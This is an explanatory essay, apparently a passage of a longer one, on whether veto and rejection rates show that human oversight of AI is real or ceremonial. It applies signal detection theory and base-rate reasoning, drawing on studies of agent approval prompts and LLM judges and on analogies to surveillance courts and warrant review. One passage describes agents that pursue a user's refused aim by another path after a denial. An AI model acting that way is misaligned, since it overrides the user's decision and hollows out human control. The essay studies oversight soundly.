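# Can veto and rejection rates show whether AI oversight is real or ceremonial?

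## What is being counted, and what would make oversight real?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch an AI system, or examine it before release, with the power to step in when something looks wrong. Laws require it and AI companies promise it. The makers of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or sending messages) build it into their products as prompts that require the user's approval. Any organisation that does this kind of review can count how often its reviewers refuse. The usual measure is the rejection rate, which is the number of rejected cases divided by the number reviewed.

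A rejection rate of zero can come from a reviewer who approves everything without reading it, or from one who reads closely but has received only sound cases. It can also come from anticipation, when applicants who expect a refusal fix or withdraw their weak cases before the reviewer sees them. How worrying a low count is depends on the base rate, the share of submitted cases that a reviewer ought to reject, which is usually unknown.

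Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, discuss a person who watches a system and deliberately does nothing. If the system would have continued anyway, the person makes no causal difference to that output. Baum and Laux still deny that such a person is idle, because the person would have intervened if the output had been defective, and much of effective oversight consists in this readiness to intervene. It is hard to count because logs don't record what would have happened.

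### The four counts

A veto is a reviewer's decision that stops a release or an action. A conditioned release is one that the reviewer approves only with required changes or limits. An override is a person's decision to depart from what an AI system recommends or is about to do, as when a doctor rejects a program's diagnosis or a programmer refuses an agent's command. A red team deliberately attacks a system to find out how it fails, and its objections are the failures it reports as reasons to change or hold back a release.

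| Count | Numerator | Denominator | Who keeps the record | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked deployments | Releases that a reviewer vetoes | All releases submitted for review | The developer; a regulator, where one has a say | A handful of cases a year |
| Conditioned releases | Releases approved with required changes or limits | All releases submitted for review | The developer, often only in minutes and drafts | The same handful |
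| Overridden agent actions | Actions that a person refuses or changes | Actions put to a person for approval | The agent software, in its logs | Thousands a day in a large team |
| Red-team objections | Objections raised | Tests run, or releases examined | The red team and the developer it reports to | In bursts around each release |

With so few releases a year, a single veto can change the rate a lot, and so can the definition of a refusal. If a board reviews five models and demands changes to every one before approving it, its veto rate is zero, or 100 per cent if conditions count as refusals. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, has the responsible body choose between adoption, conditional adoption, modification and discontinuation, which are better categories than yes and no. Ahn also wants reports on an AI system's fairness to give the numerator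 and denominator, the period covered and how the sample was chosen. Reports on vetoes could follow the same rule.

Agents take enough actions to calculate a rejection rate, but the rate depends on which actions are counted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents damage users' files, mentions hundreds of prompts per session, so a dozen busy users can reach thousands in a day. Agents also take many actions that no person sees. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, the software sends 200 of them to a person, and she rejects four, she has rejected 2 per cent of what she reviewed and 0.04 per cent of what the agent did. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) calls the share of actions sent to a person the escalation rate and measures it against a target band. Consequential actions go through without review when the rate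 is too low, and reviewers wear out when it is too high.

Unlike a veto or a rejection, a red-team objection is advice and doesn't stop anything by itself. A team that runs more tests will probably raise more objections, whatever the state of the model. The share of objections that led to a change might be a more useful measure, but it requires someone to track the outcome of each one.

In nearly every row of the table, the organisation under scrutiny also keeps the record.

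### A two-part test

Oversight is real when the decision depends on whether the case is bad, and when a refusal binds.

Oversight is real if the reviewer's decisions depend on the case and the reviewer's refusals bind, and ceremonial if either condition fails. Decisions depend on the case if the reviewer rejects a larger share of bad cases (the catch rate) than of sound cases (the false-rejection rate). If the two rates are equal, the reviewer does no better than rejecting cases at random. A refusal binds if what the reviewer rejected does not go ahead anyway.

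A veto rate doesn't show whether a board blocked the right models or whether the company complied. For example, a company might submit ten models to its review board, two of them dangerous. The board could veto two at random, and the company could comply. Or the board could study all ten and veto the two dangerous ones, but the chief executive could release them anyway. In both cases the board would report two vetoes in ten, as it would if it had vetoed the dangerous models and the company had withheld them.

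A user's refusal can fail to stop what an AI agent is doing, even if nobody defies it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, points out that agents are designed to look for another path after a user denies a request. Often the user wants this, because the agent can finish the job without touching a sensitive file. But if the user objected to the aim rather than the particular command, the agent may still achieve that aim, even though the log shows an override.

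A framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, supports both halves of the test. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when judgement, set criteria or the law call for it. Under this framework, people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. Gaube, Langer and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, in which the overseer gathers cues until there is enough evidence to act. Monitoring can fail because a cue never arrives, or because the overseer misses or misreads it. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether acting is feasible without too great a burden.

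Their hospital example shows refusals at different scales. A radiologist overrides an AI tool's reading of a head scan. A governance committee limits the tool to certain patient groups, much like a release with conditions. A clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions, which amounts to a veto. Counting only the radiologist's overrides would miss the committee's limits and the suspension.

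The two-part test is a minimum. Gaube and colleagues set a higher standard, judging oversight's effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A reviewer who catches one bad case in fifty, wrongly rejects almost nothing and is always obeyed would pass the two-part test but prevent very little harm.

Baum and Laux distinguish being in the loop from overseeing. A person in the loop can be a gate, whose input the system needs to produce a decision, or a switch, who can stop or redirect a system that otherwise runs by itself. Someone who has to click "approve" on every decision is a gate, but Baum and Laux say the clicking does not make them an overseer if they only rubber-stamp. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI. They assign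 oversight to the switch, though they allow one person to hold both roles. This seems a little too neat for release boards, because a board whose signature the company needs is a gate, and it can still tell good models from bad and enforce its refusals.

A rejection rate is easier to calculate for a gate, which produces a yes or no for every case, than for a switch, which produces a list of interventions with no obvious denominator. But with a gate, reviewers can also end up just clicking through cases.

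Other work tends to stress one half of the test, either how the reviewer works or what happens afterwards. *LAAF* (2026), an accountability framework for applications built on language models, contrasts ceremonial review, meaning formal sign-off, with substantive review, in which the reviewer actively questions the evidence and reasoning. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, a paper on military uses of AI research, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that ethics reviews without the formal authority to halt anything become a kind of laundering, in which documenting that a problem was considered substitutes for changing the decision.

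Sahoo and colleagues add a toy model in which the intervention a review achieves is the amount of documentation, times the enforceability of the judgement, times the restraint of the organisations involved. Without a veto, responsibility spreads over *n* actors and enforceability is α<sup>n−1</sup>/n, where α is the probability that each actor coordinates. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, enforceability is about 0.13. They assume that a binding veto sets it to 1. Because they chose these numbers themselves, the model illustrates their argument but isn't evidence for it. Since the model multiplies its factors, more documentation prevents nothing if enforceability is zero.

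### Two ways attention fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even well-rested reviewers acting in good faith can show it, because the output is fluent and usually right, checking it takes effort, and people who see the machine's answer before forming their own view are more likely to agree with it (anchoring). A biased reviewer's decisions depend less on the merits of each case, so bad proposals are approved along with good ones. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires, among other things, that overseers of high-risk systems be able to stay alert to automation bias.

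Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention as they answer many approval requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how users get used to the prompts and start approving without scrutiny, so the control no longer works as a check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two guards, programs that decide which agent actions a person must approve. Guard A sends five requests, and the person reads each one. Guard B requests approval for every action, and by the three-hundredth harmless request the person is primed to keep approving, so a malicious action late in the sequence goes through. Guard B produces far more recorded human decisions than Guard A but a worse result.

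### The case for counting and the case against

On one view, rejection rates are a necessary check on any claim of oversight. An organisation can easily name a reviewer, draw a box on a chart and collect signatures, but it is hard to check whether the reviewer is able to override the system. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties in AI contracts, notes that Article 14 requires a human who has this ability, and that a regulator can verify it no better than a client can. According to the paper, if anything determines whether the human fallback is real before late 2027, it will be contracts. Outsiders can at least demand a record of refusals and compare it over time. An organisation that cannot produce one has probably not been monitoring its reviewers.

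The opposing position is that veto and rejection rates mislead because too many things affect them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time, as a possible sign of growing acquiescence, but the same decline would appear if the agent made fewer mistakes. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure, so repeated approvals may not reflect trust or even a preference.

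A high rejection rate doesn't show that oversight is real either. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined 4,551 judgements by language models checking other AI systems' work on compliance tasks, where the evidence of any error was always visible. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some checkers to confidently reject correct work, but did not make them miss errors. On a dashboard that shows only the rejection rate, those checkers would look strict. The study tested machines, not people, but the same problem would arise with any reviewer who rejects too much.

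People can also manufacture dissent, which means making objections or refusals to satisfy a measure rather than because the case deserves them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring of overseers is subject to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. For more direct evidence, they suggest planting known errors and checking whether the overseer catches them. These seeded cases are test cases with known right answers, placed among real ones without the reviewer's knowledge. Because the tester knows which seeded cases are bad, the tester doesn't need to know the base rate of bad cases among the real ones.

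Ahn argues that a declaration of human oversight does not prove it exists, so one must verify how often reviewers reject and correct the system's outputs, along with their reasons, the time they spend, their training and how they handle exceptions. Ahn also warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of desirable oversight, and asks for qualitative review of individual cases as well. These positions are consistent, because one can require the rate without relying on it alone. The paper is conceptual and reports no data, so it does not establish how much weight the rate should carry relative to the other evidence. The disagreement is over how much an outsider can infer from the rate when no other evidence is available.

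### The auditors' deadline

Outsiders will soon face that question. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The accord set no deadlines. Reuters reported the first ones on 4 December, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to have an internal safety-monitoring team and an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

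Auditors will need to request evidence, and a count of releases blocked or approved with conditions is among the easiest kinds for a company to provide. None of the dated commitments specifies what evidence an auditor should collect or what happens if the auditor objects. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work.

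## How much can a rejection rate tell you on its own?

A rejection rate depends both on what a reviewer receives and on how the reviewer handles it. Suppose that N cases come in and the base rate is b, so that bN of them are bad. A reviewer with a catch rate of C and a false-rejection rate of F rejects C × bN bad cases and F × (1 − b)N sound ones. Adding them and dividing by N gives the rejection rate, R:

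R = b × C + (1 − b) × F

An outsider who sees only the rejection rate R has one equation with three unknowns, so reviewers of very different quality can have the same rate. Suppose two reviewers each receive the same 1,000 cases, of which 20 are bad.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad cases rejected (of 20) | 18 | 3 |
| Sound cases rejected (of 980) | 10 | 25 |
| Rejection rate | 2.8% | 2.8% |
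| Catch rate | 90% | 15% |
| False-rejection rate | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Bad cases approved | 2 | 17 |

Both reviewers would report 28 refusals. B isn't refusing entirely at random, because 28 cases picked at random would include about 0.5 bad cases on average, and B catches three.

Knowing one of the three unknowns may not help much. If an auditor learned that the base rate was 2 per cent, the 28 refusals could still include all 20 bad cases or none of them. Epidemiologists rearrange the same equation to b = (R − F) / (C − F) to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They can do this because someone has already measured the test's error rates on people whose condition was known. A release board rarely has such measurements of its own decisions. The formula also fails when a reviewer rejects bad and sound cases equally often, because C then equals F, the denominator is zero,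 and the rejection rate does not depend on how many bad cases came in.

By the same algebra, if the share of bad cases doubled from 2 to 4 per cent, A's rejection rate would rise from 2.8 to about 4.6 per cent, but B's would only reach 3.0 per cent. A flat rejection rate is therefore a bad sign if there is independent reason to think the incoming cases have got worse. Without such a reason, it could have many explanations.

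All of this assumes that people agree on which cases are bad. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, note that inaccurate outputs are fairly straightforward to identify, but that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. Release decisions have the same difficulty, because two auditors who disagree about which models should have been blocked will calculate different catch rates from the same decisions.

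### Skill and strictness

Signal detection theory, which Langer and colleagues propose as a way to study human oversight, separates two things that both affect a rejection rate. Bad cases look worse to the reviewer on average, but they overlap with sound ones, and the reviewer rejects whatever looks worse than some threshold. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell bad cases from sound ones. The criterion is where the reviewer sets the threshold, which reflects how ready the reviewer is to say no. Langer and colleagues call this readiness response bias, and they argue that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and response bias. A badly designed interface or too little time to look, two of the obstacles that Gaube and colleagues list, would make the signs of a bad case harder to detect.

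If the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, both quantities come straight from the catch rate and the false-rejection rate:

sensitivity (d′) = z(C) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(C) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell bad cases from sound ones, and a lower criterion means that the reviewer rejects on weaker evidence. Reviewer A has a d′ of about 3.6 and a criterion of about 0.5. Reviewer B has a d′ of about 0.9 and a criterion of about 1.5, so B is worse at telling bad cases from sound ones and more reluctant to reject.

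Now suppose that B's manager asks for more rejections, or sets a quota for them. B lowers the threshold but gets no better at reading cases. With d′ held at 0.9, the results would be roughly these:

| | Bad cases rejected (of 20) | Sound cases rejected (of 980) | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| B as before | 3 | 25 | 2.8% |
| B, stricter | 10 | 177 | 18.7% |
| B, stricter still | 18 | 630 | 64.8% |
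| A, for comparison | 18 | 10 | 2.8% |

B can match A's catch rate only by rejecting nearly two-thirds of all cases. Being stricter does catch more bad cases, and the extra rejections may be justified where a missed case would be catastrophic. But a rise in B's rejection rate from 2.8 to 18.7 per cent would not mean that B had become better at telling good cases from bad ones.

*Beyond Accuracy* found the same pattern in language models, which rejected more correct work when an elaborate account of it was attached. Half of the recommendations were correct and half contained a planted error. When the evidence wasn't labelled with the option it concerned, the most elaborate account raised false rejections from 39 to 60 per cent, averaged over five models. The catch rate was already 99 per cent, so it could hardly rise. Sensitivity stayed roughly flat (a d′ of 2.4 without an account and 2.7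 with the longest one), while the criterion fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The overall rejection rate would therefore have risen from about 69 to 80 per cent, with nearly all of the additional rejections falling on correct work. The shift also varied a lot between models. One open-weight model went from rejecting 58 to 96 per cent of correct recommendations, while the rates for two Claude models moved by 8 and 11 points.

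Whether that trade is worth making depends on the base rate. *Beyond Accuracy* calculates that, with an even split of good and bad work, the detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as harmful as a false rejection. If the same error rates held in a stream where 2 per cent of cases were bad, as in the example of A and B, a missed error would have to be over 700 times as harmful.

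The clearest demonstration that more rejection can come with worse judgement is a study of language-model judges that vet an agent's planned actions before they run. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (Han, Yan and Zhang, 2026) varied how many planned actions a judge read at once. The researchers took correct plans for tasks such as handling a shop's orders and refunds, and made a bad version of each by changing the last action, for instance so that the agent exchanged an item for one the customer hadn't requested. The task software accepted every altered action, so only a judge that understood the request could catch it. The judge saw each plan separately, at lengths of one, two, three, five and eight actions. The main judge, Llama-3.3-70B, had the following results on the shop tasks.

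| Actions read at once | Catch rate | False-rejection rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.35 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.11 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.04 |

The last column shows informedness, which is the catch rate minus the false-rejection rate. It is zero for a judge that rejects everything, approves everything or flips a coin. Someone who tracked only the catch rate would choose eight actions, where the judge barely distinguished good plans from bad. The other five judges, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, rejected every clean shop plan at that length. All six did best at one or two actions, on the shop tasks and in a second test environment.

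From one action to two, the judge caught slightly more errors and its false rejections fell by more than half. If 2 per cent of plans were bad, its rejection rate would have dropped from about 43 to 21 per cent while its judgement improved. A manager watching only the rate might have worried that the judge was becoming too lenient.

The criterion doesn't explain all of this. Han and colleagues also asked the judges for a probability of error, so they could test whether a different threshold would fix the judgments of long plans. On the shop tasks it did not, because the judges were worse at ranking bad plans above clean ones when the plans were long. In the second environment, the larger judges showed no detectable decline in ranking from two actions to eight, which fits a shift in threshold. Much of the trouble on the shop tasks came from missing information. A judge that reads eight actions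 before any of them has run can't see what the earlier lookups returned. When the experimenters supplied those results, false rejections at eight actions fell from 94 to 29 per cent. The exact percentages shouldn't carry much weight, because the shop figures rest on only 31 clean plans and false rejections were about a third as common on plans drafted by a model. The finding that correct and false rejections rose together is much more secure, since it held for every judge on the shop tasks.

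People's thresholds also move, sometimes with no visible effect on their performance. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, some explored the evidence with an AI tool that made no recommendation, and others saw AI recommendations that were right 70 per cent of the time. Compared with working alone, seeing recommendations lowered people's threshold for answering yes by 0.19 to 0.34 on the criterion scale, but neither sensitivity nor accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their threshold was no different. Finding themes in words is very different from making a release decision, and saying yes to a theme isn't the same as refusing an AI's output. Still, the experiment suggests that redesigning a reviewer's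 screen could change their refusal rate.

### Twelve releases without a veto

Another problem is that release boards decide very few cases. A board might review twelve releases and veto none. If 5 per cent of releases deserve a block, and a working board catches 90 per cent of those and never blocks a sound release, its chance of vetoing a given release is 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, and its chance of approving it is 0.955. If the releases are independent, the chance that a working board approves all twelve is 0.955<sup>12</sup>, or about 58 per cent.

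A ceremonial board that approves everything would produce the same record every time, so the record is 1 / 0.58, or about 1.7, times as likely under the ceremonial board as under the working one. This is weak evidence that the board is ceremonial, and would move someone who began with even odds to a probability of 63 per cent.

The evidence reaches 20 to 1 after n releases without a veto, where 1 / 0.955<sup>n</sup> = 20. Taking logarithms gives n = ln 20 / −ln 0.955 = 2.996 / 0.046, or about 65. A company with four major releases a year would need about sixteen years to make that many. The answer depends heavily on the assumed base rate.

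| Share of releases that deserve a block | Chance that a working board vetoes none of twelve | Odds favouring "ceremonial" | Veto-free releases needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 | about 331 |
| 5% | 58% | 1.7 to 1 | about 65 |
| 20% | 9% | 10.8 to 1 | about 15 |

So a critic who thinks that one frontier model in five is unfit for release can reasonably find twelve approvals damning, while a company that thinks the figure is one in a hundred can be unconcerned. They would disagree more about the models than about the board. When companies anticipate the board's decisions, fewer of the models it reviews are unfit, which moves the base rate towards the top row.

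Most of the other assumptions matter less. If the working board also blocks 1 per cent of sound releases by mistake, the odds after twelve approvals rise to about 2 to 1, and about 54 releases are enough for 20 to 1. The exception is the assumption that each release is good or bad independently of the others, which can seriously distort the calculation. One company's models share staff, methods and incentives, so bad releases probably cluster. If half of all companies never submitted a bad model and the other half submitted one 10 per cent of the time, the average would still be 5 per cent, but the odds in favour of "ceremonial" after twelve approvals would be only 1.5 to 1. No run of approvals, however long, could push the odds past 2 to 1, because half of the working boards would never see anything they ought to block.

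It is also easy to read too much into a single veto. In this calculation, a ceremonial board is one that never refuses. One veto rules out that kind of board, but not one that occasionally blocks a release for show.

### What a rate can still show

When there are many cases and the share of bad ones is known, a rejection rate far below that share shows that the reviewer is missing most of them. The catch rate can't exceed the rejection rate divided by the base rate (R / b), and it reaches that limit only if every refused case was bad. If 10 per cent of an agent's requests are bad and the user refuses 2 per cent of all requests, the user has caught at most a fifth of the bad ones. A user who approves every request has caught none, and over many requests chance is an unlikely explanation. If each request had a 2 per cent chance of being bad, a reviewer with a 90 per cent catch rate would approve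 1,000 in a row less than once in 70 million tries.

Likewise, when the rejection rate is higher than the base rate of bad cases, some of the refusals must be mistaken. Reviewer B refused 28 cases when only 20 were bad, so at least eight of the refused cases were sound.

Outside experiments, the base rate has to come from a source such as a careful second review of a random sample, or seeded cases. In an experiment, the researchers set it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, classify heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. The system's reliability fell from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally zero. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so every override was correct, and the override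 rate of 58 per cent was also the catch rate. But an observer who believed the system was still 90 per cent reliable would have concluded from the same 58 per cent that the physicians were rejecting more than half of its correct recommendations. Most of the physicians could not have corrected that observer, because only 37.5 per cent reported noticing that the system had become less reliable, even when asked directly about changes in it.

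A rate can also reveal a sudden change, even when nobody knows the base rate. US immigration judges granted 38 per cent of the asylum cases they decided in August 2024 and 19 per cent a year later, according to *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) from TRAC, a nonpartisan project that publishes data on the courts. In June 2026 they denied 94 per cent, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). A swing that large over thousands of cases a month can't be noise. By the identity, either the mix of cases changed, the judges' decisions on similar cases changed, or both did.

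Following the same reviewers over time can help narrow down why a rejection rate changed. The Trump administration had replaced much of the bench, and only 43 per cent of the judges who decided asylum cases in fiscal 2026 had been serving before the president took office. But TRAC looked separately at the 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal 2021 to 2026. Three-quarters of them denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021, by 33 percentage points on average, so new appointments don't explain the whole change. The judges may have become stricter, or they may have received different cases under different policies. TRAC lists case types, detention and current immigration policy among the influences on a judge's denial rate. The figures also don't show whether the judges made more mistakes in 2021 or in 2026.

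If cases are assigned at random, then over enough cases every reviewer faces about the same base rate, so a large gap between two rejection rates has to come from the reviewers rather than from the mix of cases. TRAC uses this reasoning to compare judges within one court, which works only if the courts assign cases at random, as the agency that runs them claims. In 2025, TRAC found that one judge in San Francisco granted asylum in 4.8 per cent of cases and another in 97.1 per cent.

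If two judges draw from the same mix of cases and every case has one right answer, their rejection rates can differ only through mistakes, so the gap between the rates can't be larger than the judges' two error rates added together. The San Francisco gap is 92.3 points, so under those assumptions at least one judge was wrong in 46 per cent of cases or more. The rates don't show which one. The two judges may not have had the same mix of cases, though, because the figures cover six years, and judges who served in different years would have met different applicants and policies.

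At present, people overseeing AI seldom review comparable cases. Programmers usually review their own agents' requests, so a cautious programmer working on a test server and a careless one working on live customer data see different proportions of requests that should be rejected. A company could fix this by sending a random sample of requests to a common pool of reviewers. That wouldn't work for a handful of model releases, because even with 100 cases per reviewer, chance alone can move a reviewer's rejection rate by up to ten points either way.

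Random assignment is much more useful when someone also finds out what happened to the cases that the reviewer let through. *Missed diagnoses*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, describes a study of 4.67 million chest X-rays from veterans' emergency rooms, which were assigned to radiologists at random. David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu counted a pneumonia as missed if a patient whom the radiologist had cleared returned within ten days and had it then. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more cases. They would have missed fewer if radiologists had differed only in strictness. Differences in skill accounted for 39 per cent of the variation in how often radiologists diagnosed pneumonia and 78 per cent of the variation in missed cases.

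The diagnosis rates alone would have made the least skilled radiologists look like the most careful, but the record of return visits corrected that impression. A company could similarly track approved agent actions to see which ones later caused damage, although it would still count an approval as correct if nobody noticed the damage. It couldn't do this for a vetoed release, because nobody learns what the model would have done.

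## Can a reviewer who almost never refuses still be effective?

A reviewer who almost never refuses can still be effective if applicants anticipate the refusals. Usually, applicants first submit some weak cases and learn the standard from the reviewer's refusals and reasons. They then repair the weak cases they can and drop the rest. After a while, the threat of refusal keeps most weak cases from being submitted, so the reviewer rarely has reason to refuse.

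The political scientist Carl Friedrich named this the rule of anticipated reactions in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). People adjust to what they expect a more powerful person to want, so that person may never have to give an order or punish anyone. The influence is therefore very hard to observe.

Suppose two agencies each draft 1,000 surveillance requests a year, 200 of them bad, and each agency has its own court to review the requests it files. Neither court refuses sound requests. The first agency knows its court is strict, so it drops or repairs most of its bad drafts. The second has noticed that its court approves nine in ten bad requests, so it files everything.

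| | Strict court | Lax court |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts dropped before filing | 100 | 0 |
| Bad drafts repaired before filing | 80 | 0 |
| Requests filed | 900 | 1,000 |
| Bad requests among them | 20 | 200 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Refusals | 18 | 20 |
| Rejection rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Bad requests approved | 2 | 180 |

The two courts have the same rejection rate, though one approves ninety times as many bad requests as the other. The strict court has most of its effect on the 180 drafts that the agency dropped or repaired, which don't appear in the court's statistics.

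*Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (Weingast and Moran, 1983) examines the same problem in the US Congress's oversight of the Federal Trade Commission. Congress seldom punished the agency, and many scholars had concluded that it wasn't paying attention. Weingast and Moran pointed out that Congress would have no reason to punish an agency that reliably did what it wanted, so the absence of sanctions fits both control and neglect. They then checked whether the agency's choice of cases shifted when the views of the senators overseeing it changed. It did, which is evidence of control. The same test could work for any reviewer. If applicants are anticipating the reviewer's decisions, what they submit should change when the reviewer changes.

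George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) why decided cases are a poor guide to the legal standard that courts apply. When both sides of a lawsuit can predict the outcome, they tend to settle, so mostly close disputes go to trial. If both sides also have the same amount at stake, plaintiffs win roughly half of the trials whether or not the law favours them. A change in the law changes which disputes settle, and the win rate gradually returns to its earlier level.

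When a reviewer becomes stricter, refusals should similarly surge and then fall as applicants adjust. The rate would probably settle much closer to zero than to 50%, because an applicant who stands to lose from a refusal can decide not to file. A reviewer who claims that applicants anticipate its decisions therefore needs evidence other than a low rejection rate.

### The surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is the best-known institution to make this defence. Its eleven federal judges decide in secret whether the government may monitor people it suspects of spying or terrorism, and they usually hear only from the government. *More FISC Details* (Wakeman, 2013) put the court's yearly approval rate above 99 per cent, and critics called the court a rubber stamp.

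Reggie Walton (2013), then the presiding judge, explained in two letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee that the approval rate covers only final applications, and most of the review happens before that. The government normally has to submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it against the law, often calls the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis of its weaknesses for the judge. The judge then forms a preliminary view, which might be to approve the application, impose conditions, ask for more information or hold a hearing. The staff lawyer tells the government this view, and the government can amend the application, argue for it at a hearing, file it unchanged or drop it. According to Walton, the government altered many applications before filing them and withheld others, often after hearing that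 a judge would not approve them.

Here the judge helps the government anticipate the court's view, so the government doesn't have to guess. This also explains how a court could scrutinise applications closely and still refuse almost none. Walton noted that other federal courts used a similar process for ordinary criminal wiretaps and refused even less often. They turned down five of 13,593 applications from 2008 to 2012, or about 0.04 per cent.

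The court began counting changes in the summer of 2013. From July to September, 24.4 per cent of matters involved substantive changes resulting from the court's questions or actions, excluding corrections of typing errors. This figure is much more informative than the approval rate, but it has several weaknesses. It covers only three months, and the court under criticism did the counting. Walton acknowledged that it could be a judgement call whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. The figure also combines changes to the information in an application with changes to the powers granted, so an extra paragraph of explanation could count the same as a surveillance order cut to half its length. Walton also gave no number for the applications the government withheld, which are the cases that matter most to an argument about anticipation.

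Later figures are similar. James Boasberg, who served on the court from 2014 to 2021, told a privacy conference in March 2026 that it required changes to about 20 per cent of applications before approving them (MLex, 2026). He said judges ask, for example, how the government knows that the target, and not the target's wife, will use a particular computer. The Administrative Office of the US Courts, which now publishes yearly counts, listed 1,614 applications in its report for 2017. The court modified 391 of them, denied 50 in part and denied 26 outright. Outright denials were 1.6 per cent of the total, while all denials and modifications together were 29 per cent.

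So the judges and their staff do engage with the applications. Between 2019 and 2021, the Justice Department's Inspector General investigated the separate question of whether anyone checked that the applications were true.

The first report, *Review of Four FISA Applications and Other Aspects of the FBI's Crossfire Hurricane Investigation* (2019), concerned Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. The court had approved four successive applications to monitor him. The Inspector General found 17 significant errors and omissions in them. For example, the FBI had left out that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency for several years and had told it about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The Justice Department later conceded that the last two applications lacked sufficient grounds.

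The Inspector General then looked at 29 other applications from eight FBI field offices, because one politically charged investigation might have been unusual. FBI rules require agents to keep a file of documents supporting every factual claim in an application. In a March 2020 memorandum, the Inspector General reported that the FBI could not produce the original file for four of the 29 applications. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported claims, averaging about 20 each. The full audit, published in September 2021, counted more than 400 failures to follow the rules across the 29 applications.

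Most of these failures were less serious than one would expect from their number. The FBI later found support for many of the claims outside the files. The FBI and the Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered only four of them material. But the Justice Department was judging its own applications, and the errors came to light only because somebody compared the applications with the underlying documents. The court doesn't normally make that comparison. Its lawyers check whether the facts as stated meet the legal standard, and they get any further facts they want from the government.

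This limits what anticipation can achieve, because applicants fix the problems they expect the reviewer to notice. A government lawyer who has been asked about the wife's computer once will deal with it in the next draft, but has much less reason to worry about a document the court will never see. Leaving out a fact that favours the target even makes approval more likely. The court may well have caught thin legal arguments often and false or missing facts very rarely, which is compatible with a modification rate of 20 or 25 per cent.

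### Three minutes for a search warrant

Police officers in Utah who want a search warrant must show a judge probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that a search will turn up evidence of a crime. They apply through an electronic system that records when the judge opens an application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these timestamps to study 33,465 submissions to nearly 120 judges between March 2017 and January 2020.

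Judges approved over 93 per cent of the applications at the first attempt and 98 per cent eventually. These figures leave out applications that officers withdrew before a decision. With withdrawals included, the rates fall to 89.9 and 97 per cent. The difference is small, but officers may withdraw applications they expect judges to refuse, and de Figueiredo and colleagues think judges would have denied most of the withdrawn ones.

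Utah's rejection figures resemble the surveillance court's. Judges turned down about one application in ten at first, and officers resubmitted seven in ten of those and got them approved. But the review times make it harder to believe that the Utah judges, too, were sending weak applications back for repair. Half of all reviews took about three minutes or less, and one in ten took less than a minute. Those times run from opening the file to issuing the warrant, so the judges probably spent even less time reading.

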